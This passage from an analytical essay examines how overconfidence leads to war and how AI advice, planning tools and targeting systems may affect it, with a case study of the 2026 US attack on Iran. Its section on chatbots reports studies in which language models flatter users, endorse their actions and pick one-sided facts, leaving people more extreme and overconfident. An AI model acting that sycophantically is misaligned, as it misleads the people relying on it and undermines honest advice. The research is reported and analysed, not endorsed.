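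Unlike the trials with programmers, the games connect faith in an untested technology with a decision to attack. But the weapon was not AI, and no company had tried to sell it to the players. Some players may have used it because every other choice looked worse, like the leaders in 1941 who gambled to avoid a certain loss. To show that the industry had influenced a real decision to go to war, researchers would need a record of what a leader expected before and after hearing a company's claims, and of what the leader would have done without hearing them.

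## AI advisers and the confidence of those who use them

AI can make a leader too sure of winning even if he has no AI weapons. A staff officer might ask a language model whether an offensive will work and get mostly arguments in favour. He might accept a wrong answer from software that is usually right, or treat a forecast of 63 per cent as if it were a measurement. Planning software might also produce so many plans that one looks excellent by chance.

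### Chatbots that agree with their users

Language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on its effects, with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o (Hedrih, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 2026). Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version instructed to affirm their views, and some with a version instructed to question them. A fourth group talked about dogs and cats. Everyone rated their opinion of gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation. The second experiment used a newer model and three other political issues.

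Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their opinions, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average in intelligence, empathy and other qualities, which is a form of overplacement. People thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

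In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some chatbots present facts and others only praise or dispute the user's opinion. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on certainty, while flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An official who ignores compliments could therefore still become too certain, because the facts he receives may all be true but support only one side.

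Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot that chooses facts to fit its user's view can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know how the facts were chosen. Suppose an officer thinks an enemy army is equally likely to break or hold, and reports of desertion are twice as likely if it is going to break. He tells a chatbot that he expects it to break, and the chatbot finds five reports of desertion. If he treats them as a random sample, each one doubles the odds that the army will break, and his estimate rises from 50 to 97 per cent. But if the chatbot would have found five such reports either way, his estimate should stay at 50 per cent.

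Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but someone might easily guess that they go up by two. In each of three rounds, people stated their guess and how confident they were in it, and a chatbot then gave them another set.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
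|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9 per cent | Up 5 points |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4 per cent | Up 10 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1 per cent | Down 21 points |
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5 per cent | Down 57 points |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. However, the puzzle was abstract, people had nothing at stake, and more of those in the random group left without giving a final confidence rating.

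In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts, which resemble an international crisis in that the AI gets only one side's account. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

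Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic AI with an AI designed to avoid sycophancy, not with having no AI. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a list of 30, such as how to invest money, how much tax someone owed and how much to give a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided without AI or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

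The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was sycophantic, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between the final decisions of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82 per cent had predicted that AI would push people further apart. People became more confident, but they also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified.

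When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, the benefit almost disappeared, but the chatbot still did not push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the rest of what the chatbot says. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than others did, perhaps because they had learned to discount the flattery. A leader who knows his officials are afraid to give him bad news can discount their optimism in the same way.

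The number puzzle may have turned out differently because the chatbot could help only through the examples it chose. In the decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann studied, a chatbot could also supply facts and arguments that the user had not considered. They add that in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, only models with special instructions, not ordinary ones, affected political opinions. Ordinary chatbots may therefore do little to entrench most users' views. A model that loyal staff had instructed to support the leader's policy would be more worrying.

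How sycophantic a model is also depends on how the user phrases a request. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested three models and found almost no sycophancy when users asked a question. When users stated the same idea as a claim, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher. An officer who asks "Will the offensive succeed?" may therefore get a more balanced answer than one who writes "I believe the offensive will succeed".

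### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had ten seconds or less to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice, sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst.

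Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, skill at the task and other differences.

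Cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

They suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

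Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials and were far more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Some may have been overconfident in their first answer, while others may have distrusted the AI. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to the crew rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system.

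Better software may not solve automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors from this bias with systems that were consistently very accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. A staff that has seen a planning tool succeed in every exercise may stop checking it and then miss its first serious mistake in a war.

People who use AI may also overrate their own work. For *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test using ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than people usually do without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their own scores less accurately, so technical knowledge may not protect a planner from overconfidence. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial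 were similarly wrong to think AI had made them faster.

### What a percentage leaves out

A government that asks whether a war has a reasonable chance of success may want an answer in numbers. The ethicist Neil Renic argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) that a percentage from an AI system would be misleading because "success" means different things in different wars. For Ukraine it could mean surviving as an independent state, regaining the territory Russia has taken since 2022, or retaking Crimea as well. Suppose a model puts the chances of these outcomes at 90, 35 and 10 per cent. A leader who hears only that Ukraine has a 90 per cent chance of success could badly misjudge what the war will achieve.

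Renic thinks a sufficiently advanced system would have predicted a quick and certain victory for NATO in Libya in 2011. The prediction would have been right about the fighting but would not have covered the country's political collapse afterwards. He also warns that data on weapons, money and geography can draw attention away from morale, will and luck. In Vietnam, American officials relied on enemy body counts and other statistics, and underestimated how long North Vietnam and the Vietcong would keep fighting.

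These problems come more from the question and the evidence than from the use of numbers. A forecast of 60 per cent expresses more doubt than a general's promise of victory, and it is easier to check against results. The officials Friedman studied were also overconfident when they used phrases such as "almost certain". McGeorge Bundy put the chance that bombing North Vietnam would succeed at 25 to 75 per cent, a range wide enough to show that the outcome was hard to predict. A model's estimate of 63 per cent would be misleading if its range were equally wide but not reported.

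Renic acknowledges that AI could help leaders reject wars they cannot win, because it does not feel anger or want revenge. But he fears that leaders would treat moral and political choices as technical problems. Prediction cannot settle what would count as a just peace or how many lives it is worth.

In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) worry more about deference to AI than about numerical precision. They argue that leaders may mistake a model's fluent answers for careful judgment and trust its recommendations too much. They also say that existing language models cannot really deliberate or seek the truth. That claim was a poor guide to what AI could do by late 2026, when models had proved major mathematical theorems. But the warning about deference does not depend on that claim, because leaders may defer even more readily to a model with such a record, including on questions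 about war where nobody has tested it.

### A hundred plans instead of ten

AI can also worsen the strategist's curse, which makes the best-looking of several plans seem better than it is. In the earlier example, choosing among ten plans made a true 40 per cent chance look like 63 per cent, because the staff's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points.

If software offers 100 plans with the same true odds and the same spread of errors, the highest estimate is on average 2.51 standard deviations too high. The best-looking plan then appears to have a 40 + 2.51 × 15 = 78 per cent chance of success, although it is no better than the others. With ten plans, A insisted on 53 per cent of the stakes when B would concede only 50. With 100, A insists on 68 per cent, so the gap grows from 3 percentage points to 18.

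The result changes if the software does more than add plans.

| Illustrative case | Apparent chance of the best-looking plan | Its true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 equally good plans, errors of 15 points | 63 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 100 equally good plans, errors of 15 points | 78 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 100 equally good plans, errors of 9 points | 63 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 100 plans that are variations on 10 ideas, with the same error for every variation | 63 per cent | 40 per cent |
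| 10 plans whose true chances vary by 15 points, errors of 15 points | 73 per cent | 56 per cent |
| 100 plans whose true chances vary by 15 points, errors of 15 points | 93 per cent | 67 per cent |

Software that reduced the errors from 15 points to about 9 would offset the effect of having 100 plans instead of ten. If the extra plans were only minor variations on the first ten, they would add little to the leader's overestimate. When some plans really are better than others, a longer list helps him find one with a higher true chance of success, 67 per cent instead of 56, but he overestimates that chance by more.

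Software could also correct for the selection. In the last case, half of the variation among the estimates comes from errors. The staff should therefore move the highest estimate halfway back towards the average of 40 per cent, from 93 to 67 per cent. They could also have a separate team judge the chosen plan without seeing the first estimate. If that team's errors were independent, its estimate would be right on average.

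In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments, called DASH, to test AI planning tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second experiment, human staff wrote three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. At those rates, 100 plans would take the staff almost nine hours and the software 80 seconds. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. With 300 plans, the 78 per cent figure would rise to 83 per cent.

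These tools matched weapons to targets and did not plan whole wars. Software can check those matches against known facts, such as an aircraft's range, so its errors may be much smaller than 15 points. The exercises show how quickly AI can produce options, but not how many war plans a leader would consider or how accurately anyone could judge them.

A plan's flaws can also make it look better. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI plans in the second experiment would not have worked, for instance because they used the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The department considered the software about as accurate as people, but said a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

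Suppose 30 of 100 equally good plans overlook an obstacle, and this makes those 30 look, on average, 15 points better than they are. With the same random errors as before, the best-looking plan would be one of the 30 about 85 per cent of the time. A staff that checked a random sample of the plans would find most of them sound, but would still usually choose a flawed one if it picked the plan that looked best.

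The software did better in the third experiment. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those that people wrote in about 19 minutes. Richards and Arrington add in *The Machine Staff* (2026) that the company behind the tool had first cleaned and organised the data. They explain that a "viable" plan is roughly one that could work with the available fuel and forces. A hurried commander might misread the figure as a 97 per cent chance of defeating the enemy.

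Staff in the third experiment came to trust the software more as they used it, though one officer described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" that people needed to improve. Richards and Arrington say that by October 2026 the Pentagon had launched Agent Network, a system that turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds but leaves the choice of targets to people.

### AI as a more cautious forecaster

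AI could also reduce overconfidence if its forecasts are better calibrated than those of officials. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which models and people forecast future events, including armed conflicts. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, and lower scores are better. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best model tested, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. It expected models to match superforecasters in about November 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. The scores are adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, so they are not directly comparable with those of Friedman's officials.

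A model can forecast fairly accurately and still be too certain. In December 2025 Lukas Nel tested five leading models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, and found all five overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best calibrated, and its probabilities differed from how often events happened by 12 percentage points on average. Friedman's officials were further off when they gave probabilities of 90 or 10 per cent, though on different questions. Both forecasting results predate the much stronger models of late 2026.

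Even a model that is very well calibrated on thousands of questions could misjudge a war between major powers, because it would have few similar cases to learn from. Its forecast would also depend on the information its users gave it. If a general staff supplied its own plans and hopeful reports about the enemy, the model's estimate of the odds might simply reflect the staff's optimism.

A leader can ask a model to argue against his plan. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, disagreeable chatbots made people less certain, but people also thought the chatbots were highly biased. A leader might dismiss the criticism he ordered as biased too. In the number puzzle, chatbot examples that contradicted people's guesses helped less than random examples, though both kinds fitted the true rule. A staff might therefore learn more from a fair sample of past offensives than from a list of objections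 to its own plan.

AI might help two governments agree. Suppose A puts its chance of winning a war at 72 per cent, while B puts A's chance at 48. They cannot settle because the 24-point gap exceeds their combined war costs of 20 points. If AI advice narrowed the gap by a fifth, as it did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, it would fall to about 19 points and a settlement would become possible. The experiment is only an analogy, since its participants had no secrets from one another and no reason to suspect the chatbot of working for the other side.

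### From cadets to heads of government

None of these experiments involved a head of government or asked people to estimate their own country's chance of winning a war. The members of the public were discussing politics or making everyday decisions, usually for a few minutes, and the cadets were identifying aircraft. A leader considering war has more time, more at stake and many human advisers. He may also have stronger beliefs and fewer people willing to contradict him, so it is hard to say whether AI would affect him more or less than it affected the participants.

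Friedman found that officials were about as overconfident as people he recruited online, which suggests that the results could apply to officials too. The cadets are closer to the officers who use AI to choose targets, as American forces did in Iran in 2026, than to the president who decides whether to fight. Their average age was about 22, and the study tested whether they accepted advice, not how confident they were.

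A leader may never use the AI himself. He may instead read a summary by an aide who has removed the model's warnings, or receive reports from several agencies that use AI. Erskine and Miller expect agencies to develop their own systems and sometimes give a leader conflicting advice. Agreement among agencies could also mislead him if they used the same model. Suppose he thinks a plan is equally likely to succeed or fail, and three agencies predict success. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, he should raise his estimate to 98 per cent. If all three relied on the same model, he has heard only one opinion and should raise his estimate only to 80 per cent.

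## The American decision to attack Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war had still not ended in early December. The American decision is a useful test of whether overconfidence causes wars, because President Donald Trump and his advisers disagreed about how the war would go even though they heard much the same intelligence, often in the same room. Differences in access to secret information therefore cannot explain much of their disagreement.

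The fullest account of the decision is by Jonathan Swan and Maggie Haberman of the New York Times, reprinted in the Irish Times as *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*. They interviewed people involved in the decision but did not name them. The account appeared after the war had disrupted the world's oil supply, so some of these people had a reason to exaggerate their earlier doubts.

### Sixteen days in February

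The Israeli prime minister, Binyamin Netanyahu, had been pressing for a major attack for months. On 11 February he made his case to Trump in the White House Situation Room, with the director of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, appearing on a screen. Netanyahu's team said that a campaign could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks. They expected Iran to be too weak afterwards to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and saw little risk to American interests in neighbouring countries. They also thought that street protests, with Mossad's help, could bring down the government, and a short video showed possible new leaders, including the exiled son of Iran's last shah. Trump replied that it sounded good to him.

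American analysts spent the night checking the plan, which they divided into four parts: killing Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei; crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours; a popular uprising; and a new government under a secular leader. They judged the first two achievable and the other two unrealistic. The next day John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, called the Israeli scenarios for a change of government "farcical". He added that it could still happen, because wars are unpredictable, but nobody should treat it as an achievable aim. General Dan Caine, the president's top military adviser, said that the Israelis usually "oversell". Trump replied that changing the government would be "their problem", but he remained interested in killing Iran's leaders and dismantling its armed forces.

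In the following days Caine warned that a major campaign would use up scarce American weapons, including missile interceptors, and that he saw no quick way to replace them. He also warned that Iran might block the strait and that securing it would be extremely difficult. Trump dismissed this risk because he assumed Iran would give in first.

Caine never told Trump not to attack. He thought his job was to present options and risks, and some listeners felt that he argued every side at once. He might describe a serious difficulty and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision bombs. Trump appeared to think that the bombs offset the difficulty, but they do not make up for a shortage of interceptors.

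The vice-president, JD Vance, was the strongest opponent of an attack. He warned Trump of regional chaos and heavy casualties, and told associates that nobody could predict how Iran would retaliate if its government's survival was at stake. He preferred no attack, then argued for a limited one. When Trump seemed certain to order a large campaign, Vance argued for overwhelming force to finish it quickly.

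At the last meeting, on 26 February, Vance called the war a bad idea but promised to support it. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the United States should not attack Iran to change its government but could destroy its missile programme. The treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to manage an oil shortage, were not invited. Trump said, "I think we need to do it," and gave the order the next afternoon.

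### What they expected and what happened

American and Israeli air strikes killed Khamenei and several other senior officials on the first day. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him as supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab states, and tanker traffic through the strait soon almost stopped. The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft explains in *Overconfidence is the Achilles’ heel of leaders* that Iran did not need a naval blockade, because a few drone strikes were enough to convince insurers and shipping companies that the route was unsafe.

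The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April, but talks failed and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. In June they tried again and reached a preliminary agreement that left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026, *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*). The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June, which lasted about three weeks. *Iran strikes three vessels near Strait of Hormuz* (Brown and Harvey, 2026) reports that Iran fired on three commercial ships on 7 July, which an American official called a "gross violation" of the memorandum. ABC News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026) reports that by the next day the two countries had exchanged new strikes and Trump had suggested that negotiations might be "over".

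AP's *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported that no way out was in sight in late August, although Trump had repeatedly said that the war was won or a deal nearly complete. In September, negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections, partly because of the war. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reports that Trump afterwards called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks.

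By early December there was still no settlement. Trump said the United States was "waiting" on Iran but did not announce a return to talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*. Oil flows through the strait were about 48 per cent of their pre-war level, according to the data company Kpler, cited in Iran International's *Shipowners increase oil transfers to avoid Iranian attacks* (2026). The Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion as of November.

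| Expectation in February | Who held it | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| The war would be quick | Trump | No settlement after nine months |
| Iran would give in before closing the strait | Trump | Iran closed it, and oil flows were still about half the pre-war level |
| Iran would be too weak to close the strait | Netanyahu | The same |
| An uprising could bring down the government | Netanyahu | The government was still in power |
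| The United States could kill Khamenei | American analysts | He died on the first day |
| The United States could cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours | American analysts | Iran struck several neighbours and was still attacking ships |
| The war would drain American weapons stocks | Caine | Stocks were running down by August |

*Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) is the source for the last result. The sceptics clearly predicted the war better than Trump and Netanyahu did, but even the analysts who rejected half of the Israeli plan seem to have been too hopeful about the other half. Bombing badly damaged Iran's conventional forces, but Iran could still threaten its neighbours and their shipping with the cheap weapons that survived.

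Nobody in Swan and Haberman's account gives a probability, so it is impossible to measure anyone's calibration. Trump might have known that a long war was possible and been unlucky. But he dismissed a specific warning about the strait because of a specific, mistaken assumption about Iran.

### Lessons from easy victories

Toft attributes the error to overconfidence caused by recent success. On 3 January 2026, American commandos captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, at his compound without any American deaths. According to The Irish Times, Trump saw the raid as more evidence that American forces were unmatched.

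Toft argues that clean victories are "dangerous teachers" because they make the next enemy look as manageable as the last. She teaches what she calls a hubris/humility index, which rises the more leaders overrate their own abilities, underrate the enemy's and dismiss uncertainty. One cause of a high score is availability bias, in which leaders judge the next operation by the most recent one. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, made a similar mistake when he dismissed fears of an oil disruption because prices had barely moved during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

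The United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites during that war, and Iran's weak response strengthened Trump's belief that a new war would be quick. That response was poor evidence, because a government that can survive a limited strike has good reason to hold back and avoid a bigger war. Suppose a weak Iran would always respond mildly to a limited strike, and a strong but cautious Iran would do so 80 per cent of the time. If Trump initially thought the two equally likely, a mild response should have raised his estimate of the chance that Iran was weak only from 50 to about 56 per cent. It was also weak evidence of what Iran would do once its enemies had killed its leader.

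The Venezuelan raid was even less informative about a long war, because American forces only had to surprise and seize one man, not protect tankers from drones for months. Toft thinks Ukraine should have been the more relevant example, since it had used cheap drones to inflict huge losses on a stronger attacker for four years while the United States watched and helped fund Ukraine's defense.

Her explanation fits what Trump reportedly said in private. About two weeks before the war, the commentator Tucker Carlson asked him how he knew everything would be okay. "Because it always is," Trump replied. He may only have wanted to reassure a worried friend, but his answer relies on his past luck rather than on anything about Iran.

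The effect of the January raid in Venezuela is harder to show. Before the war of June 2025, Netanyahu had already impressed Trump with what Israel's forces could do, and Trump had wanted to weaken Iran for years. Only a record of what Trump expected before and after the raid could separate its effect from his earlier confidence. His choice of advisers may also have played a part. Years earlier, Caine had impressed him by saying that the United States could defeat the Islamic State group much faster than others predicted, and Trump later promoted him. A president who promotes people for optimistic forecasts that come true will tend to get advisers who are optimistic, lucky or both. Caine, however, turned out to be one of the more cautious advisers on Iran.

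### Warnings that reached the president

Toft writes that American planners did not foresee that Iran would strike countries across the region. But Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues from the public record that the intelligence agencies warned of regional risks, including the danger to the strait, and that the president went to war anyway. Caine's warnings support this view. Toft's criticism therefore applies better to the planners than to the intelligence agencies. Toft also cites Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, who said after a closed briefing that officials had not planned for a closure of the strait and could not say how to reopen it safely. Either account could explain this, since officials can be warned of a closure without preparing for it.

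*When Warning Loses to Permission* uses the term "permission capture" for cases where good intelligence reaches the president but has less influence because he values advisers who give him permission to act over those who complicate the decision. His advisers learn to supply what he wants, or at least to soften their objections. Putin's subordinates may have been too frightened to give him bad news before he invaded Ukraine. Trump got the bad news, but his advisers made it easy to ignore. Only Vance told him plainly that the war was a bad idea, and he promised his support in the same sentence. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worries but did not think it was her place to raise them in front of others.

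Just Security also considers a kinder interpretation, that Trump faced mixed evidence and made a defensible choice that turned out badly. It rejects this because most senior security officials bluntly dismissed the idea that force could change Iran's government. That reason is weaker than it looks, because the evidence was mixed on the aims that Trump cared about most. He had said that his decision did not depend on changing the government, and the same analysts told him that he could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours.

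The warning about the strait is better evidence against the more charitable interpretation, because it concerned the war that Trump chose to fight. In Swan and Haberman's account, nobody cites an American assessment that Iran would surrender before closing the strait. The closest support for that prediction came from the Israelis, and Caine had just told Trump that they oversell.

The timing of the warnings may also have mattered. Several advisers said that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks before he gave the order, so he may have heard many of their warnings after that. The Rubicon theory predicts that warnings have less effect once a person has decided. But the account does not show that his confidence rose after he decided, so it is consistent with the theory but does not test it.

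### The case for attacking

The administration said it attacked to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and to end the threat from its missiles. It argued that diplomacy had failed and also cited the Iranian government's killing of thousands of protesters in January. In December it said its pressure was working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Washington* (2026) that 100 days of economic isolation had halted Iran's oil trade and driven its currency to a record low. The currency had indeed fallen past 3 million rials to the dollar, according to Iran International's *Iran FM defends January crackdown, vows to repeat it if necessary* (2026).

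Iran was poorer and weaker than in February. But the isolation campaign began about six months into a war that Trump had expected to be quick, so its results do not show that his expectation was sound.

Netanyahu gave a different reason to attack soon. He admitted the risks but argued that waiting was riskier, because Iran would build more missiles and protect its nuclear programme better. Everyone in the room understood that Iran could build missiles and drones faster and more cheaply than the United States could build interceptors. His argument is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, and it could justify an attack even by leaders who were not overconfident.

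Whether it does depends on the losses they expect from a war. Suppose a government expects losses of 10 from a war now, losses of 30 from the same war in two years, and a 50 per cent chance that it will have to fight by then. Waiting would bring losses of 15 on average, so it attacks. If a war now would really bring losses of 25, it should wait, even though it is right that the threat is growing. A government certain that it will have to fight eventually would attack in either case, because 25 is still less than 30. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made almost this argument at the last meeting, when he said that they would have to deal with the Iranians eventually, so they might as well do it now. If he was too sure that war was unavoidable, he was also overconfident, but about the future of the dispute and not about American strength.

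Some critics put more weight on Israel's interests. Israel could gain from American help even if the war left the United States worse off, so Netanyahu had a reason to sound optimistic whatever he believed. Caine made much the same point to Trump. The White House counsel, David Warrington, argued at the last meeting that if Israel was going to attack anyway, the United States should join in. But Israeli persuasion cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump knew that his own analysts had rejected much of the presentation, and his view of Iran had been close to Netanyahu's for years.

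It is also possible that Trump knowingly gambled. He considered Iran uniquely dangerous and was willing to take great risks to stop it from getting a nuclear weapon. He could also become the first president to bring down a government that had opposed the United States for 47 years and had plotted to kill him. A leader with these motives might attack even if he judged the odds accurately. This explanation fits his willingness to go ahead without any promise of a new government, but not his dismissal of the threat to the strait. If he had understood that risk, he would have had a reason to invite the treasury and energy secretaries to the last meeting.

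The evidence best supports the view that the attack had mixed motives and that overconfidence about the war's cost and length made it look much better than it was. No one can know whether Trump would have attacked if his expectations had been accurate. His envoys, Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff, told him that they could probably negotiate something with Iran but that it would take months. He might have found talks more attractive if he had expected nine months of war and an oil crisis.

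### Whether Iran's leaders misjudged too

No comparable account describes what Iran's leaders said to one another before the war, so we have to infer their beliefs from what they did. Their clearest mistake came in late February, when Khamenei and other senior officials planned to meet above ground in daylight after the largest American military build-up in the region since 2003. American and Israeli intelligence found out, and the two countries attacked sooner for the chance to kill the officials together. Iran's leaders may have believed that the United States would not attack during negotiations, or that they could keep the meeting secret.

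The conduct of Iran's leaders in the talks is more ambiguous evidence of overconfidence. Kushner and Witkoff offered Iran free nuclear fuel for the life of its programme, to test whether it wanted enrichment for energy or for a bomb. The Iranians refused and called the offer an assault on their dignity. If they thought that Trump was bluffing or that they could win a war with few losses, they were overconfident. But they also had reason to doubt any American promise, because Trump had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying with it. Like Japan's leaders in 1941, they may have expected a war to go badly and still preferred it to the terms on offer.

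Iran's preparations suggest that its leaders took the danger seriously. A decentralised defence plan allowed Iranian forces to keep fighting after Khamenei's death. The leaders were right that Iran could close the strait, and the government survived. They were less accurate in predicting how their neighbours would respond. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran after it struck their territory. Iran's attack on the three ships in July ended a truce that had lifted the American blockade. Its leaders may have overestimated how much pressure they could put on the United States, or thought that the Americans had already broken the bargain.

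Mutual optimism is therefore plausible but unproven. The war does not need it as an explanation, since one overconfident government is enough.

### Maven, Claude and the school at Minab

American forces used AI extensively once the war began. Their main decision-support system, Palantir's Maven, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and suggests targets to officers. It included Anthropic's model Claude. The Washington Post reported that Maven had proposed hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American command for the Middle East also used Claude to assess intelligence and simulate battle scenarios.

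The command said its forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Careful checking is difficult at that pace. If one officer needed half an hour to review each target, reviewing 1,000 would take 500 hours. If 1 per cent of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets were out of date, ten targets would be wrong.

On the first day a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Trump at first blamed Iran. In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. According to the inquiry, officers had used outdated data about a building that had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

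People disagree about whether AI contributed. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped select the school. Others blamed the people who had failed to update the data, which would have been wrong with or without AI. Both AI and the outdated data could have contributed, because software that processes old data quickly can leave less time to notice the mistake. But a rushed staff without AI could have made the same mistake, so the strike does not show that officers trusted the software too much.

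### Speed and strategic success

John Arquilla, a longtime scholar of military technology at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that striking targets quickly did not bring strategic success. The course of the war supports him. Al-Monitor's *US expands Iran campaign with strikes on oil tankers* (2026) reports that by September, months of periodic bombing of the Revolutionary Guards' military sites had not stopped the Guards' attacks in the strait, and the United States had begun to strike Iranian tankers instead.

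A simple calculation helps to explain why. Suppose Iran has 200 small crews that can each attack one ship a month in the strait, and insurers will cover the route only if there are no more than four attacks a month. The United States must then eliminate 98 per cent of the crews to reopen it. If AI helps it find and hit 90 per cent of them in a day instead of a month, 20 crews remain and the strait stays closed, so the added speed helps only if the software also finds the crews that are hiding.

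The killing of Khamenei is another example. O'Hanlon had warned that AI might make such an opening strike look like a quick way to win. Iran's government replaced Khamenei with his son and kept fighting.

Arquilla's argument does not show that fast targeting was useless. If targeting had been slower, Iran might have fired more missiles and done more damage, and nobody can observe how that war would have gone. The United States also failed for reasons that no targeting system could have fixed, such as having no plan for the strait. Fast targeting would have contributed to overconfidence only if leaders expected it to make the war short.

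No public evidence shows that AI made anyone more confident in the decision to attack. In Swan and Haberman's account, Trump's confidence came from his faith in American forces, the raid on Venezuela, Iran's weak response in June 2025 and Netanyahu's presentation. Nobody in the account mentions AI or cites a model's forecast. At the last meeting, Hegseth estimated how long the campaign would take with a given level of forces. Staff might have used simulations to prepare that estimate, but no public source reports this.

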